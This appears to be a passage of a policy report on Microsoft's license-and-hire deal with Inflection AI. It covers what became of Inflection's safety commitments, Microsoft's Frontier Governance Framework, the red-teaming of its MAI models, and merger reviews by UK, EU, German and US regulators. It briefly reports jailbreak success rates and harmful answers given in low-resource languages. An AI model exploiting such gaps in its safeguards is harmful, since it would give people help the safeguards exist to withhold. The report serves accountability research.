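| Public reporting | 3 of 7 | Accounts of capabilities, known limitations and forbidden uses |
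| Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 | The safety team, and work with the child-protection group Thorn |
| Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | Nothing |

The four watermarking points don't reflect anything Inflection did, because the researchers gave them to any company whose main models did not produce audio or images. Inflection therefore got full marks on this commitment, though it said two weeks later that it had no system for it. Without those four indicators, it has 7 points out of 26, or 27%. The point for membership in the consortium run by a US standards agency doesn't set Inflection apart, because all 16 companies were members.

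Inflection scored far lower than the other six companies that made White House commitments in July 2023. Those six all scored at least 66.7%, and Inflection was 30 percentage points behind the lowest of them. Part of the gap comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. All six belonged to it, and membership was generally enough to meet two of the information-sharing indicators. Without those two, Inflection would still trail the lowest of the six by seven indicators.

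The zero for the security of model weights looks worse than it probably is. It strongly suggests that Inflection had published nothing on the subject, but is weak evidence that its weights were unprotected. Ten other companies, including Meta and Nvidia, also got zero. In its October 2023 policy, Inflection described limits on access to data and code without mentioning weights, and said that for security reasons it could not disclose all its measures. The encryption and access rules it described in an email to the Brennan Center are the sort of evidence the scorers were looking for, but the email came after their cut-off date.

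The researchers gave Inflection no credit for red-teaming because it had published too little about what the tests covered, although it had written about working with outside experts.

### The credit for the safety team

Only Inflection and Google got the point for empowering a trust and safety team. To earn it, a company had to name such a team and show that it had the resources or the authority to deal with risks. The companies that missed it included OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft, which had hired most of Inflection's staff.

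The scorers justify the credit by saying that the safety team "is authorized to block malicious actors and implement mitigations", and the only source they cite is the October 2023 policy. Inflection AI wrote it five months before almost all its employees left. The scorers cite no evidence that the team still existed at the end of 2024, or that anyone on it still had the power to stop a launch.

This resulted from the scoring method, not a mistake by the scorers. They searched for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a document from before or after the deal could count. They also excluded press reports and outside analysis, for the reasonable purpose of letting companies control their scores through what they publish. News that Inflection had lost nearly all its staff therefore could not lower its score, even if the scorers had read it.

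Two other points, for the bug bounty and for known limitations, are also based only on the October 2023 policy. Without these three points, Inflection would have 8 out of 30, or 27%, and only Apple would have scored lower. Only the point for reporting capabilities clearly reflects work by the remaining company, which earned it with sample prompts and responses in its developer documentation.

Scoring this way is defensible because Inflection had not withdrawn the policy, so it was still telling the public that it had such a team, and readers were entitled to hold it to that. But such a score measures what a company says about itself. This is normally close to what the company does, because the people who wrote the policy are mostly still there to carry it out. In a license-and-hire deal, those people leave but the policy stays in place, so the remaining company keeps the credit for work it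 may no longer be able to do.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their progress, for example six months after making a commitment. Inflection's report would have been due in January 2024, two months before the deal, so it would have described the old team. Accounting for the change would have required repeated reports, or a rule that old documents no longer count after a major loss of staff.

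Later evidence about the safety team is limited. In January 2025 Inflection wrote that "dedicated AI safety teams" helped it find weaknesses before release, but it didn't give the teams' size or repeat the 2023 promise that they could bar a model from launch. The job advertisement from early 2026 shows that the company wanted to hire someone to lead product work on safety and trust. That counts in its favour, but an open position doesn't show that a working team existed, and the 2023 policy had stressed that the safety team did not answer to a product team.

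### The record on each promise

The table uses the earlier numbering of the 18 promises. "No public evidence found" does not rule out private evidence, since Inflection may have shown documents to customers or governments.

| No. | Promise | What the public record contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red-team models | Internal testing, on the company's word; no public evidence found of results |
| 2 | Share information on risks | Membership of the US consortium; a safety dataset, on the company's word |
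| 3 | Protect unreleased weights | Encryption and restricted access, on the company's word |
| 4 | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | A closed pilot in 2023; a later program, on the company's word |
| 5 | Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | No watermarking system as of January 2025 |
| 6 | Publish reports on models | Some on capabilities and limitations; no public evidence found of safety results |
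| 7 | Prioritise research on societal risks | Work on bias, on the company's word; no public evidence found of published research |
| 8 | Help with society's greatest challenges | No public evidence found |
| 9 | Let an independent safety team bar a launch | Safety teams in January 2025, on the company's word; no public evidence found that they could bar a launch |
| 10 | Open the bug bounty to the public by the end of 2023 | No public evidence found |
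| 11 | Publish a technical safety paper | No public evidence found |
| 12 | Supply safety documentation with each new model | No public evidence found for Inflection 3.0 |
| 13 | Expand red-teaming to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Announced as under way in 2023; no public evidence found of results |
| 14 | Publish research on the effects of personal AI | No public evidence found; a consumer survey in July 2026 |
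| 15 | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | No public evidence found |
| 16 | Set limits on severe risk | No public evidence found |
| 17 | Assign people and resources, and report on it | A safety job advertised in early 2026; no public evidence found of a report |
| 18 | Explain any change of approach | White's remark to TechCrunch in November 2024 |

On a strict reading, the model-specific White House promises (numbers 1 and 3 to 6) probably never bound Inflection, so if the company didn't do what they describe, it didn't necessarily break a promise. The same excuse doesn't apply to any failure to follow the October 2023 policy.

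The clearest case is the technical safety paper, which Inflection had been announcing since the summer of 2023. Such a paper would normally contain safety tests or results from attempts to break the model, and Wang and colleagues found neither from Inflection by the end of 2024. In January 2025 the company wrote that it "plan[s] to provide" regular public reports and technical papers. It did not mention an existing paper, though that would have been the obvious thing to send to researchers who had asked for evidence. The old team shares responsibility, since it had eight months to publish the paper between the July 2023 blog post and its departure.

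Inflection 3.0 is a fairer test of the remaining company because the company released it seven months after the deal. The policy promised "applicable safety documentation" with each new model, but the capability examples contain no safety results. Wang and colleagues also credited Inflection with describing known limitations, but they relied on the October 2023 policy, which was a year older than the model. They found no description of suitable uses for Inflection 3.0 or of its effects on fairness or bias.

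Inflection was due to open its bug bounty program to the public by the end of 2023, while Suleyman's team was still in charge, but there is no sign that it did. In January 2025 the company wrote of an "ongoing partnership" with HackerOne, a firm that connects companies with independent security researchers, and said that the program covered its AI features. This suggests that the bounty survived the deal in some form, perhaps a larger one. But HackerOne also runs invitation-only programs, and there appears to be no public page for Inflection's, so it isn't clear that an ordinary researcher could take part.

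In the same email, Inflection told the Brennan Center that the bounty had "initially focused on traditional systems and platform vulnerabilities", but according to the October 2023 policy, the pilot had also covered weaknesses in the model itself. One possible explanation is that whoever wrote the email had not worked on the pilot.

After the deal, Inflection seems to have gone from commissioning tests by outside experts to considering whether to do so. In 2023 it wrote that it already commissioned them. By January 2025, according to its email, it was "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams to evaluate our AI models", which might include hiring security researchers or academics. The email also mentioned feedback from "independent audits" but didn't say who had carried them out or what they had examined. It described no work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

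Inflection's promise to study the effects of personal AI has become more relevant since the company returned to consumer products. It had expected to release that research around the start of 2024. The closest publication so far is the State of Consumer AI Research Report, which came out two and a half years later with the launch of Inflection AI Labs. The findings Inflection announced are more like market research. For example, people reported using about two AI tools a day and said they would like AI to act as a coach, a chef or a DJ. None of the announced findings cover how a companion affects the people who rely on it, and Inflection now offers one to new parents and carers. The company says the Labs will publish more research and technical papers, so it may still produce the promised work.

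The safety framework was the only major promise that the remaining company made on its own, after Suleyman had left. METR still lists Inflection as having no framework, so the company also has no published limits on severe risk and has not said who is responsible for enforcing them. Even if Inflection had no frontier model to write about, which White's remark to TechCrunch would support, the Seoul text called for signatories to explain changes of approach in public updates. There is no sign that Inflection ever told the public that it had dropped the framework or why.

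## Which safety rules covered the people and models at Microsoft?

The people who left Inflection in March 2024 joined a company that had made the same eight White House commitments on the same day as Inflection. Microsoft also joined the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and published the safety framework they called for in February 2025. Inflection apparently never published one. The team therefore moved to a company with more written safety rules than Inflection had, but the strictest rules apply only to Microsoft's most advanced models. Suleyman's division, Microsoft AI, gave neither its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 nor its first cybersecurity model a risk rating under the framework in their main safety documents.

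### What Microsoft had promised in 2023

Microsoft's White House promises had the same scope clause as Inflection's. Microsoft (2023) also listed 14 further promises of its own in a paper dated 19 July, two days before the White House announcement. The most relevant here concern models that Microsoft "may train itself in the future".

Microsoft promised that independent outside experts would red-team its new and "highly capable" models before release, and that the tests would cover dangerous capabilities. It also promised to share summaries of the results with "key stakeholders" and to write a safety plan before it started training such a model. For OpenAI's models, which it sold through its Azure cloud service, Microsoft promised only to refer customers to OpenAI's red-teaming results.

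"Highly capable" is vague, but a model doesn't obviously have to beat every rival to qualify. The promise therefore probably covers more models than the White House text does, and it was already in place when Suleyman's team arrived.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) traces its origin to the Seoul commitments, which Microsoft made alongside "fifteen other AI labs", including Inflection. It tracks three capabilities: helping someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; helping someone carry out destructive cyberattacks; and completing expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research.

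Microsoft first runs benchmarks of six general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, which it treats as early signs of dangerous abilities. If a model shows frontier capabilities, testers assess it more deeply, using extra training, better prompts and tools to find the most it can do. Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical on each tracked capability. A model is rated high on weapons if, for example, it gives meaningful help to someone with a general scientific education who wants to make a known weapon. It is rated critical on autonomy if it can fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

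Microsoft can deploy models rated low or medium risk under its ordinary rules. Models rated high or critical need more safeguards and another assessment, and Microsoft has promised to pause development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk.

The "Executive Officers" responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program, "or their delegates", make the final decision. They receive the test results and a recommendation that must include, among other things, an argument that the benefits outweigh any remaining risk. The framework doesn't name these officers or prohibit them from delegating the decision to someone in the division that built the model.

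It doesn't name Microsoft AI either. The rules apply to "teams at Microsoft", so the division's models are covered if they meet the technical conditions. The 2025 version covered any model that Microsoft was optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them, plus any model whose pre-training (the first and usually longest stage of training) took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Microsoft defined frontier capabilities as performance significantly better than the existing best in one of the six abilities, or better than the existing best in most of them. That definition is close to the White House scope clause, and a model that only equalled its best rivals could fall outside both.

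Microsoft revised the framework a year later. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) still doesn't name the division, but it changes several of the rules.

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models with intended or expected frontier capabilities, or more than 10²⁶ operations | Models that laws such as those of the EU, California and New York treat as frontier models, and models that Microsoft substantially fine-tunes |
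| Capabilities tracked | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | The same, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation, both without thresholds |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | When a deployed model's risk profile changes materially |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publication of changes | Where appropriate | Within 30 days, if material |
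| Final decision on release | Executive Officers or delegates | Executive Officers or delegates |

The new scope is wider in one respect, because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old threshold. But the framework no longer covers a model just because Microsoft expects it to be unusually capable.

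The longer intervals are a clear weakening. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of developers' policies, had already found that some commitments seemed to weaken over time without clear justification. Microsoft did justify its changes in its change log, citing regulatory obligations and emerging industry standards. The same comparison found that a developer matching the best score on every criterion would still reach only 54%, so standards across the field were not high when Microsoft revised its rules.

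MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* reported that Microsoft had signed the code, a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

### If Microsoft used a licensed Inflection model

It is unclear whether Microsoft ever ran a licensed Inflection model in its own products. Microsoft's 2023 promises would not have covered such a model, since neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had trained it. The White House's model-specific promises would not have covered Inflection-2.5, and the 2025 framework probably would not have either.

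Some rules would still have applied. Microsoft has a company-wide Responsible AI Standard, and it had promised that people independent of the product team would red-team any high-risk system before deployment. That promise would have covered a high-risk system that used Inflection-2.5. Under the 2026 framework, Microsoft would also have to assess an outside developer's model if it fine-tuned the model with more than a third of the computation the developer had used to train it.

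Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes training the model of the same name from scratch, without distillation, which would have meant teaching it to imitate the outputs of other companies' models. This model, at least, is therefore not a modified Inflection model.

### From Copilot to Microsoft's own models

Suleyman's division began with Copilot, which used OpenAI's models, so rules about frontier models that Microsoft trained itself at first applied to little of its work. That changed in 2025 with MAI-1-preview. Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* reported that Microsoft had trained the model on roughly 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with more than 100,000 for xAI's Grok models. At typical efficiency, 15,000 of these chips would need about six months to perform 10²⁶ operations. MAI-1-preview therefore probably fell below the computation threshold,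 and whether the rules covered it would have depended on how capable Microsoft expected it to be.

In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team in November 2025 and said he would lead it himself. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), an interview about Microsoft's plan to become self-sufficient in AI, reported that Ali Farhadi was leading the team by August 2026. Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI. With a newcomer in charge of the most advanced work, it was getting harder to identify a distinct Inflection team that might have brought Inflection's commitments to Microsoft.

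Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, its largest known model in this series, in October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active at a time. Suleyman told employees that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the computation.

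If Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 on as much data as its predecessor, training took about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the EU's threshold. The 2026 framework would then apply, and Microsoft should already have run the first round of the benchmarks that the framework requires during and after pre-training. MAI-Base-2 is probably the first MAI model that the framework fairly clearly covers.

Microsoft AI released seven more models on 17 November. Its *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that one of them, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. Results like this expose a weakness in basing the framework's scope on the law, because the legal definitions depend largely on the amount of computation used in training. A small specialist model can fall well below the threshold and still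 be very good at the specific task the framework is meant to address.

### The safety documents for MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI published far more about the safety of MAI-Thinking-1, which it announced in June 2026, than Inflection had about any of its models. Red-teamers tested more than 2,170 scenarios in 25 policy categories, usually over five to ten turns of conversation, and Microsoft AI used their findings to train the model further. Successful attacks fell by roughly 22% across the areas Microsoft AI had prioritised for fixes. Microsoft's central AI Red Team and outside vendors tested the model separately and found, for instance, that it answered some harmful requests in Yoruba or Burmese that it refused in English.

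These figures matter less than a statement in the section on independent testing, where Microsoft AI wrote that structured evaluations of dangerous capabilities "are out of scope for this release". The company did test whether the model refuses requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An evaluation of dangerous capabilities would measure how much help the model could give once someone gets past the refusals. In Microsoft AI's own tests, about 27% of the most adaptive attempts to get past them succeeded, a rate similar to those of the rival models it tested.

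This is hard to reconcile with the July 2023 promise that outside experts would test highly capable models for dangerous capabilities. Microsoft could answer that the outside testing covered misuse for cyberattacks, or that a model it calls "medium-sized" isn't highly capable. The second answer would be weak, because Microsoft AI presented the model as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and human raters slightly preferred its answers to Sonnet's.

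It is less certain that the omission also broke the framework. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. That gives about 7 × 10²⁴ operations for MAI-Thinking-1 before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. This is under the EU's threshold, and reinforcement learning would have to add more than 40% for the total to pass it. Even for a model within scope, the framework requires the deeper assessment only if the first benchmarks show frontier capabilities. Microsoft may have run only those benchmarks, but its safety chapters include no results from them and no risk rating.

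The scope of the White House commitments is open to a similar dispute. If the scope clause fixes the frontier at July 2023, the red-teaming promise covered Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which is much more powerful than the leading models of that time. If the frontier moves as models improve, the promise probably did not cover the model, because raters preferred Claude Opus 4.6 in 52% of comparisons and MAI-Thinking-1 in 43%. On that reading, MAI-Thinking-1 was exempt for the same reason as Inflection-2.5, even though it was close to the best model.

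The shorter documents add little. In Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, six fields, including the one for the acceptable use policy, contain only "the provider has not supplied this information". The card refers readers to the technical report for safety and doesn't mention the framework. Microsoft AI published a separate account of the training data, the *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary*.

Microsoft's model catalogue entry, *MAI Thinking 1*, is more useful to customers. It warns that the company has not evaluated the model for fully autonomous work on untrusted material without human oversight or other controls. The internal red-teamers also left out tasks in which the model uses tools. These gaps are significant because Microsoft advertises the model for agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs tests itself, and because autonomy is one of the framework's three original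 capabilities.

### Other MAI models

The most thorough outside check documented was for a much smaller model. Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a four-part assessment by the central AI Red Team. The team measured the model's ability to do things such as generate malware and develop complete exploits, attacked its safeguards with more than a million automated jailbreak conversations, and had security experts test it by hand. An independent third party then assessed the model separately and found no critical problems. Microsoft also limited access to approved customers of one security product.

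The card calls the first set of tests "leading indicators of cyber capability", almost the framework's own term, but gives no low, medium, high or critical rating. The model was probably outside the framework's scope. With 5 billion active parameters, it would have needed about ten times as much training data as MAI-Thinking-1 to reach the EU's threshold. Microsoft AI seems to have tested it for dangerous capabilities because of its intended use. That is a sensible reason, but a model's intended use currently has little bearing on whether the framework covers it.

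Part of the documentation appears to exist because of European law. The card gives a contact address for requests under the AI Act and names an Irish subsidiary as the authorised representative.

ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Microsoft also made testing agreements in 2026 with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. These agreements could eventually lead to the outside evaluations that Microsoft promised in 2023, but they are weaker evidence than a published result for a particular model.

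### What Suleyman has said since the move

Suleyman has continued to talk about safety, mostly in terms of principles. In his November 2025 essay, he described "humanist superintelligence" as AI that is "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits", and contrasted it with an unlimited system with a high degree of autonomy. Microsoft AI later listed these principles under "Safety techniques" in the MAI-Thinking-1 model card, though that heading suggests methods. In September 2026, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a consultation on a code of conduct for the division's models.

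Suleyman's warnings became more specific that November. Abhijith (2026), in *Really, really nervous*, reported that Suleyman had called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, and noted that Microsoft was still adding AI agents to Windows 11. The framework addresses this danger, since automating AI research is its critical level for autonomy. Two days after that report, Suleyman said he fully supported an OpenAI initiative on transparency, according to 新浪网's *微软AI负责人苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议* (2026).

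None of these statements mentions what he promised as head of Inflection, and none contains anything as easy to check as the firmest promises in Inflection's October 2023 policy.

### Did Microsoft's signature fill the gap?

Microsoft had also signed the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues scored it at 73.3%, against Inflection's 36.7%. The people who could build powerful models had moved to a company with a stronger record and far more money for testing. This might suggest that no safety promises were lost in the deal, but it isn't enough to establish that.

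Much of this is true. Microsoft AI's report on MAI-Thinking-1 is much closer than anything Inflection released to the technical safety paper that Inflection kept announcing. The scores are weaker support because they predate both MAI-1-preview and the framework. They reflect Microsoft's record as a company and are little evidence of how Suleyman's division would treat its own models.

The argument also doesn't apply to people who use Pi or businesses that bought Inflection 3.0, because Microsoft's signature covers only what Microsoft builds and deploys.

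Inflection had also made promises on its own in its October 2023 policy. Microsoft had no duty to adopt them, but it has counterparts to some of them.

| Inflection's promise | Nearest counterpart at Microsoft | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| An independent safety team can bar any model from launch | Central review before release; executives decide on frontier models | Executives have the final say on frontier models |
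| A technical safety paper | Safety chapters in the MAI-Thinking-1 report | Microsoft AI published them |
| Safety documentation with each new model | Model cards and technical reports | The detail varies widely |
| Specialist red-teaming for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | A tracked capability in the framework; tests of refusals | No structured capability evaluation for MAI-Thinking-1 |
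| Research on the effects of personal AI | Red-teaming for psychosocial and mental-health harms | Looks for harmful answers, not effects on users over time |

The safety team's power to block a launch is the most important of these. Microsoft described something similar in its October 2023 response to the UK government. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes a Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft ran jointly with OpenAI to review frontier models before release. A joint board makes more sense for the OpenAI models in Microsoft's products than for MAI models, which Microsoft is building partly to depend less on OpenAI.

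A better candidate is the "central pre-release oversight process" in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, which is meant to verify that teams have dealt with risks before a release. Such a check makes little sense unless someone can refuse a release, and it covers more than frontier models. It may be stronger than what Inflection had, because the reviewers work outside the division whose models they review, while Inflection's safety team worked for the same small company and chief executive as the people building Pi.

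But Inflection had specified in writing who could stop a release. For frontier models, Microsoft's framework leaves that decision to executives, who weigh a model's benefits against its remaining risks, and gives no safety team a veto. The AI Red Team has found real problems in MAI models, and the developers have acted on them, but neither the MAI-Cyber-1-Flash card nor the red-teaming chapter for MAI-Thinking-1 describes any power for that team to stop a release.

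## Did competition regulators treat the deal as a takeover?

Three European competition authorities concluded in 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection amounted to a merger, although Microsoft had bought no shares. The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The European Commission and Germany's Federal Cartel Office never judged the deal's effect on competition because of limits on their powers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reportedly opened an investigation in June 2024 but has apparently never announced an outcome. None of these authorities is known to have attached a safety condition to the deal.

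### How the CMA found a merger

According to its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024), the CMA invited comments on 24 April 2024 and opened a formal "phase 1" investigation on 16 July. A phase 1 investigation decides whether a merger needs an in-depth inquiry. At that stage the CMA only has to believe that a merger "is or may be the case", so its findings are not a final ruling. Microsoft had little reason to challenge them in court because the CMA had cleared the deal.

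The UK's Enterprise Act 2002 sets three conditions for a review. Two or more "enterprises" must have ceased to be distinct, meaning they have come under common ownership or control. The merger must also pass a size test, and the CMA must act within four months of learning of it. The CMA met this deadline with extensions, including one for the time the parties took to comply with its demands for information.

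The Act defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business". A buyer can therefore acquire an enterprise without buying any shares, and the company that used to run it can continue to exist.

An enterprise can be difficult to tell apart from "bare assets". Merger control is not meant to cover routine hiring from rivals or purchases of used equipment. The leading case is *SeaFrance*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015. Eurotunnel had bought the ships of SeaFrance, a cross-Channel ferry operator in liquidation, and a cooperative of former employees ran them. The court upheld the regulator's finding that this was a merger, even though the ferries had been idle for months.

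Under *SeaFrance*, a buyer has acquired an enterprise rather than bare assets if the staff and equipment it takes on are worth more than what it could have hired and bought separately, because the old business had already used them together. The CMA also looks for "economic continuity", meaning that the buyer carries on at least part of what the old business did. Under its guidance, employees alone can be enough if their know-how allows an activity to continue.

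The CMA concluded that Microsoft had acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots. AI engineers recruited one at a time would not have arrived with a shared plan for consumer AI and experience of carrying it out together. Inflection's team did, and could start on Copilot immediately, including on the emotional intelligence that had distinguished Pi. The CMA held that acquiring the team and its know-how would have been enough by itself to support its conclusion. The license reinforced that conclusion, and Microsoft's access to computing clusters was not necessary to it.

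Much of the evidence for continuity came from Microsoft's board papers, Suleyman's address to Inflection's staff and the two companies' internal plans. The CMA removed nearly all of it from the published decision, so outsiders can follow its reasoning but cannot check it against the documents.

### Microsoft's objections

Microsoft argued that it had obtained "factors of production", not a business. It stressed that each employee had made an individual choice, and said that hiring from rivals is an important part of a free labour market. It contrasted this with a transfer in which a buyer and seller agree to move a whole workforce.

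The CMA replied that the legal route didn't change the economic reality that the core of the team had moved. It also thought that Microsoft's willingness to take any of these employees individually was to be expected when AI staff are scarce. The waiver agreement makes Microsoft's argument harder to accept, since an employer that is only recruiting from a rival doesn't normally pay the rival and its shareholders to give up their claims first.

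Microsoft's argument about the license was stronger. Because the license was non-exclusive, Inflection still controlled what Microsoft called the "commercial destiny" of its technology. But the CMA's test concerned what Microsoft had gained, and Inflection's continued ownership did not reduce that. The CMA also cited Inflection's need for the transition services agreement.

Microsoft also claimed that Inflection's real business was an "AI studio", in which consumer products proved that the technology worked and sales to companies would pay for it. It argued that there was no continuity because it had not continued that business model. This argument was weak because most of Inflection's staff had worked on consumer AI. The Act also covers "part of the activities" of a business, so continuing the consumer side was enough.

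On 26 August 2024, Inflection announced that it would limit free users' messages to Pi, to reduce the strain on its chips, and let them export their data. Four days later, just before the decision, Microsoft also argued to the CMA that the announcement showed Pi's future still lay with Inflection. At the time, the announcement looked at least as much like the start of a retreat from Pi. Inflection's return to Pi in 2026 strengthens Microsoft's argument, but it doesn't change what Microsoft had acquired.

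### The role of ChatGPT in the size test

Inflection's UK turnover was too low for the CMA to review the deal on that basis, so it used the "share of supply" test instead. A merger meets this test if the combined business supplies at least 25% of some category of goods or services in the UK and the merger has increased its share. The CMA has wide discretion over the category and how it measures the share. In this case it chose chatbots and measured share by their web visits in February 2024.

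On that measure, Copilot and Pi each had no more than 5% of visits, far too little to meet the threshold even when combined. The CMA reached a combined share of 60–70% by counting OpenAI's ChatGPT as part of Microsoft, reasoning that Microsoft's 2019 investment had enabled it to influence OpenAI's policy. At least on this measure, the UK review of the Inflection deal therefore depended on Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. A hiring company without such a partner might have avoided review.

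Microsoft also objected that employees have no market share, and that neither Pi nor its users had moved to Microsoft. The CMA attributed visits to Pi before the deal to the business that Microsoft had acquired. It reasoned that this business was continuing through the development of Copilot, and it treated what was left of Inflection as a third party.

### Why the CMA cleared it

Classifying the deal as a merger only gave the CMA the right to examine it. The CMA could send the deal to an in-depth inquiry only if it found a realistic prospect that the deal would substantially weaken competition. It considered two worldwide markets, one for consumer chatbots and one for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build chatbots and other products.

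Pi was about as accurate as many competing chatbots, but competitors told the CMA that they did not see its emotional intelligence as a serious threat and could readily copy its features if consumers came to value them. The CMA considered Inflection's development plans as well as its small share of visits, and concluded that the company would have struggled to win users from its rivals.

Inflection's position in foundation models was no better. None of the potential business customers that had looked at its models identified anything that made them more attractive than established suppliers' models. The CMA therefore ended its investigation without an in-depth inquiry.

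The team could be valuable enough to count as a business even though its product was too weak to matter to competition. Microsoft was paying for what the team might build with Microsoft's money and customers, while the CMA was judging what consumers would lose if Inflection stopped competing.

### The European Commission and Germany

The deal was below the EU's notification thresholds, but Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation allows member states to ask the Commission to review a smaller merger that affects trade between them and threatens competition in their territory. The Commission invited such requests after examining the deal in July 2024, and seven member states responded (European Commission, 2024).

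On 3 September, the day before the CMA's decision, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Illumina/GRAIL* that member states cannot refer a merger to the Commission if they have no power to review it under their own laws. All seven member states that had asked it to review the deal withdrew their requests, and on 18 September the Commission announced that it would take no decision. The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024) reported that the judges had also barred the Commission from encouraging national authorities to make such requests. Critics had called the practice overreach, while the Commission saw it as a way to catch large companies that buy start-ups to shut them down.

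The European Commission said in a public statement, without issuing a formal ruling, that Microsoft's agreements with Inflection amounted to a merger under EU law. It considered them a "structural change in the market" because Microsoft had obtained everything necessary to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots, and Inflection had announced a move to a different business.

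The Dutch competition authority (ACM) was one of the seven that had asked for a review. In *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, the ACM said it was worried about innovation and about fewer choices for consumers and businesses. It described Inflection as an innovative newcomer whose user base had grown substantially in a short time. The CMA's figures for early 2024 show no such growth in the UK, though the ACM may have meant an earlier period. The ACM also asked for a "call-in power", which would let it examine selected mergers below the usual thresholds.

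Germany's Federal Cartel Office, the Bundeskartellamt, can review a merger even if the target has little revenue, provided the price exceeds €400 million and the target has substantial operations in Germany. After the Commission dropped the case, the office studied Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and its shareholders. It concluded in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (29 November 2024) that the deal was a "de facto takeover" and that the price was high enough for review. But Pi had too few German users, so the office ended its proceedings.

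Andreas Mundt, president of Germany's Federal Cartel Office, said the case showed that German law could cover license-and-hire deals and even prohibit them. According to LexBlog, Mundt also suggested lowering the deal-value threshold to €300 million and taking a target's "possible or future" activities in Germany into account. The second change would matter more for a case like Inflection's, since the price was not what kept the deal outside German merger control.

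### The American investigation

Under the US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department of mergers above a certain size and then wait before completing them. Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026) put the threshold at $133.9 million for 2026. The reported price of the Inflection deal was well above that. But companies in such deals generally hold that hiring people and obtaining a non-exclusive license is not a reportable acquisition.

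The FTC reportedly opened its investigation to find out whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid review. US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) mentioned the investigation in a letter to the FTC and the Justice Department on 4 February 2026, citing a June 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report, but did not give its outcome. The senators had first complained about such deals in July 2024, and now urged the agencies to block or reverse any that broke antitrust law.

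The senators also cited an existing federal rule that could apply. If companies structure a deal to avoid notifying the agencies, the agencies can disregard that structure and decide from the deal's substance whether notification was required. The FTC may therefore not need a new rule to act against some license-and-hire deals. But it would have to show that the purpose was to avoid notification, and the public evidence about Microsoft's motives falls well short of showing that.

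Section 7 of the Clayton Act also prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, including those that companies did not have to report. An article published by NAAG suggests that the section may suit license-and-hire deals because it requires a forecast, and a start-up's importance may lie in what it could become. A case against the Inflection deal would still be difficult, since the CMA had considered Inflection's plans and found little sign of a future threat.

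### US policy in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, FTC staff warned in a report that partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers could lock in the dominance of large technology companies. A year later, under the Trump administration, FTC officials addressed license-and-hire deals more directly. Commissioner Mark Meador said on 15 January 2026 that the agency could examine talent deals even if the companies had not notified it. The next day, Chairman Andrew Ferguson said the FTC was "beginning to examine" them, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026).

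Two law firms told clients what had drawn the agency's attention. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) described a concern, besides missing paperwork, that a deal could leave a young competitor unable to compete even if nobody had bought it. Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) singled out hires combined with technology licenses, access to data or other side agreements, a description that fits the Inflection deal.

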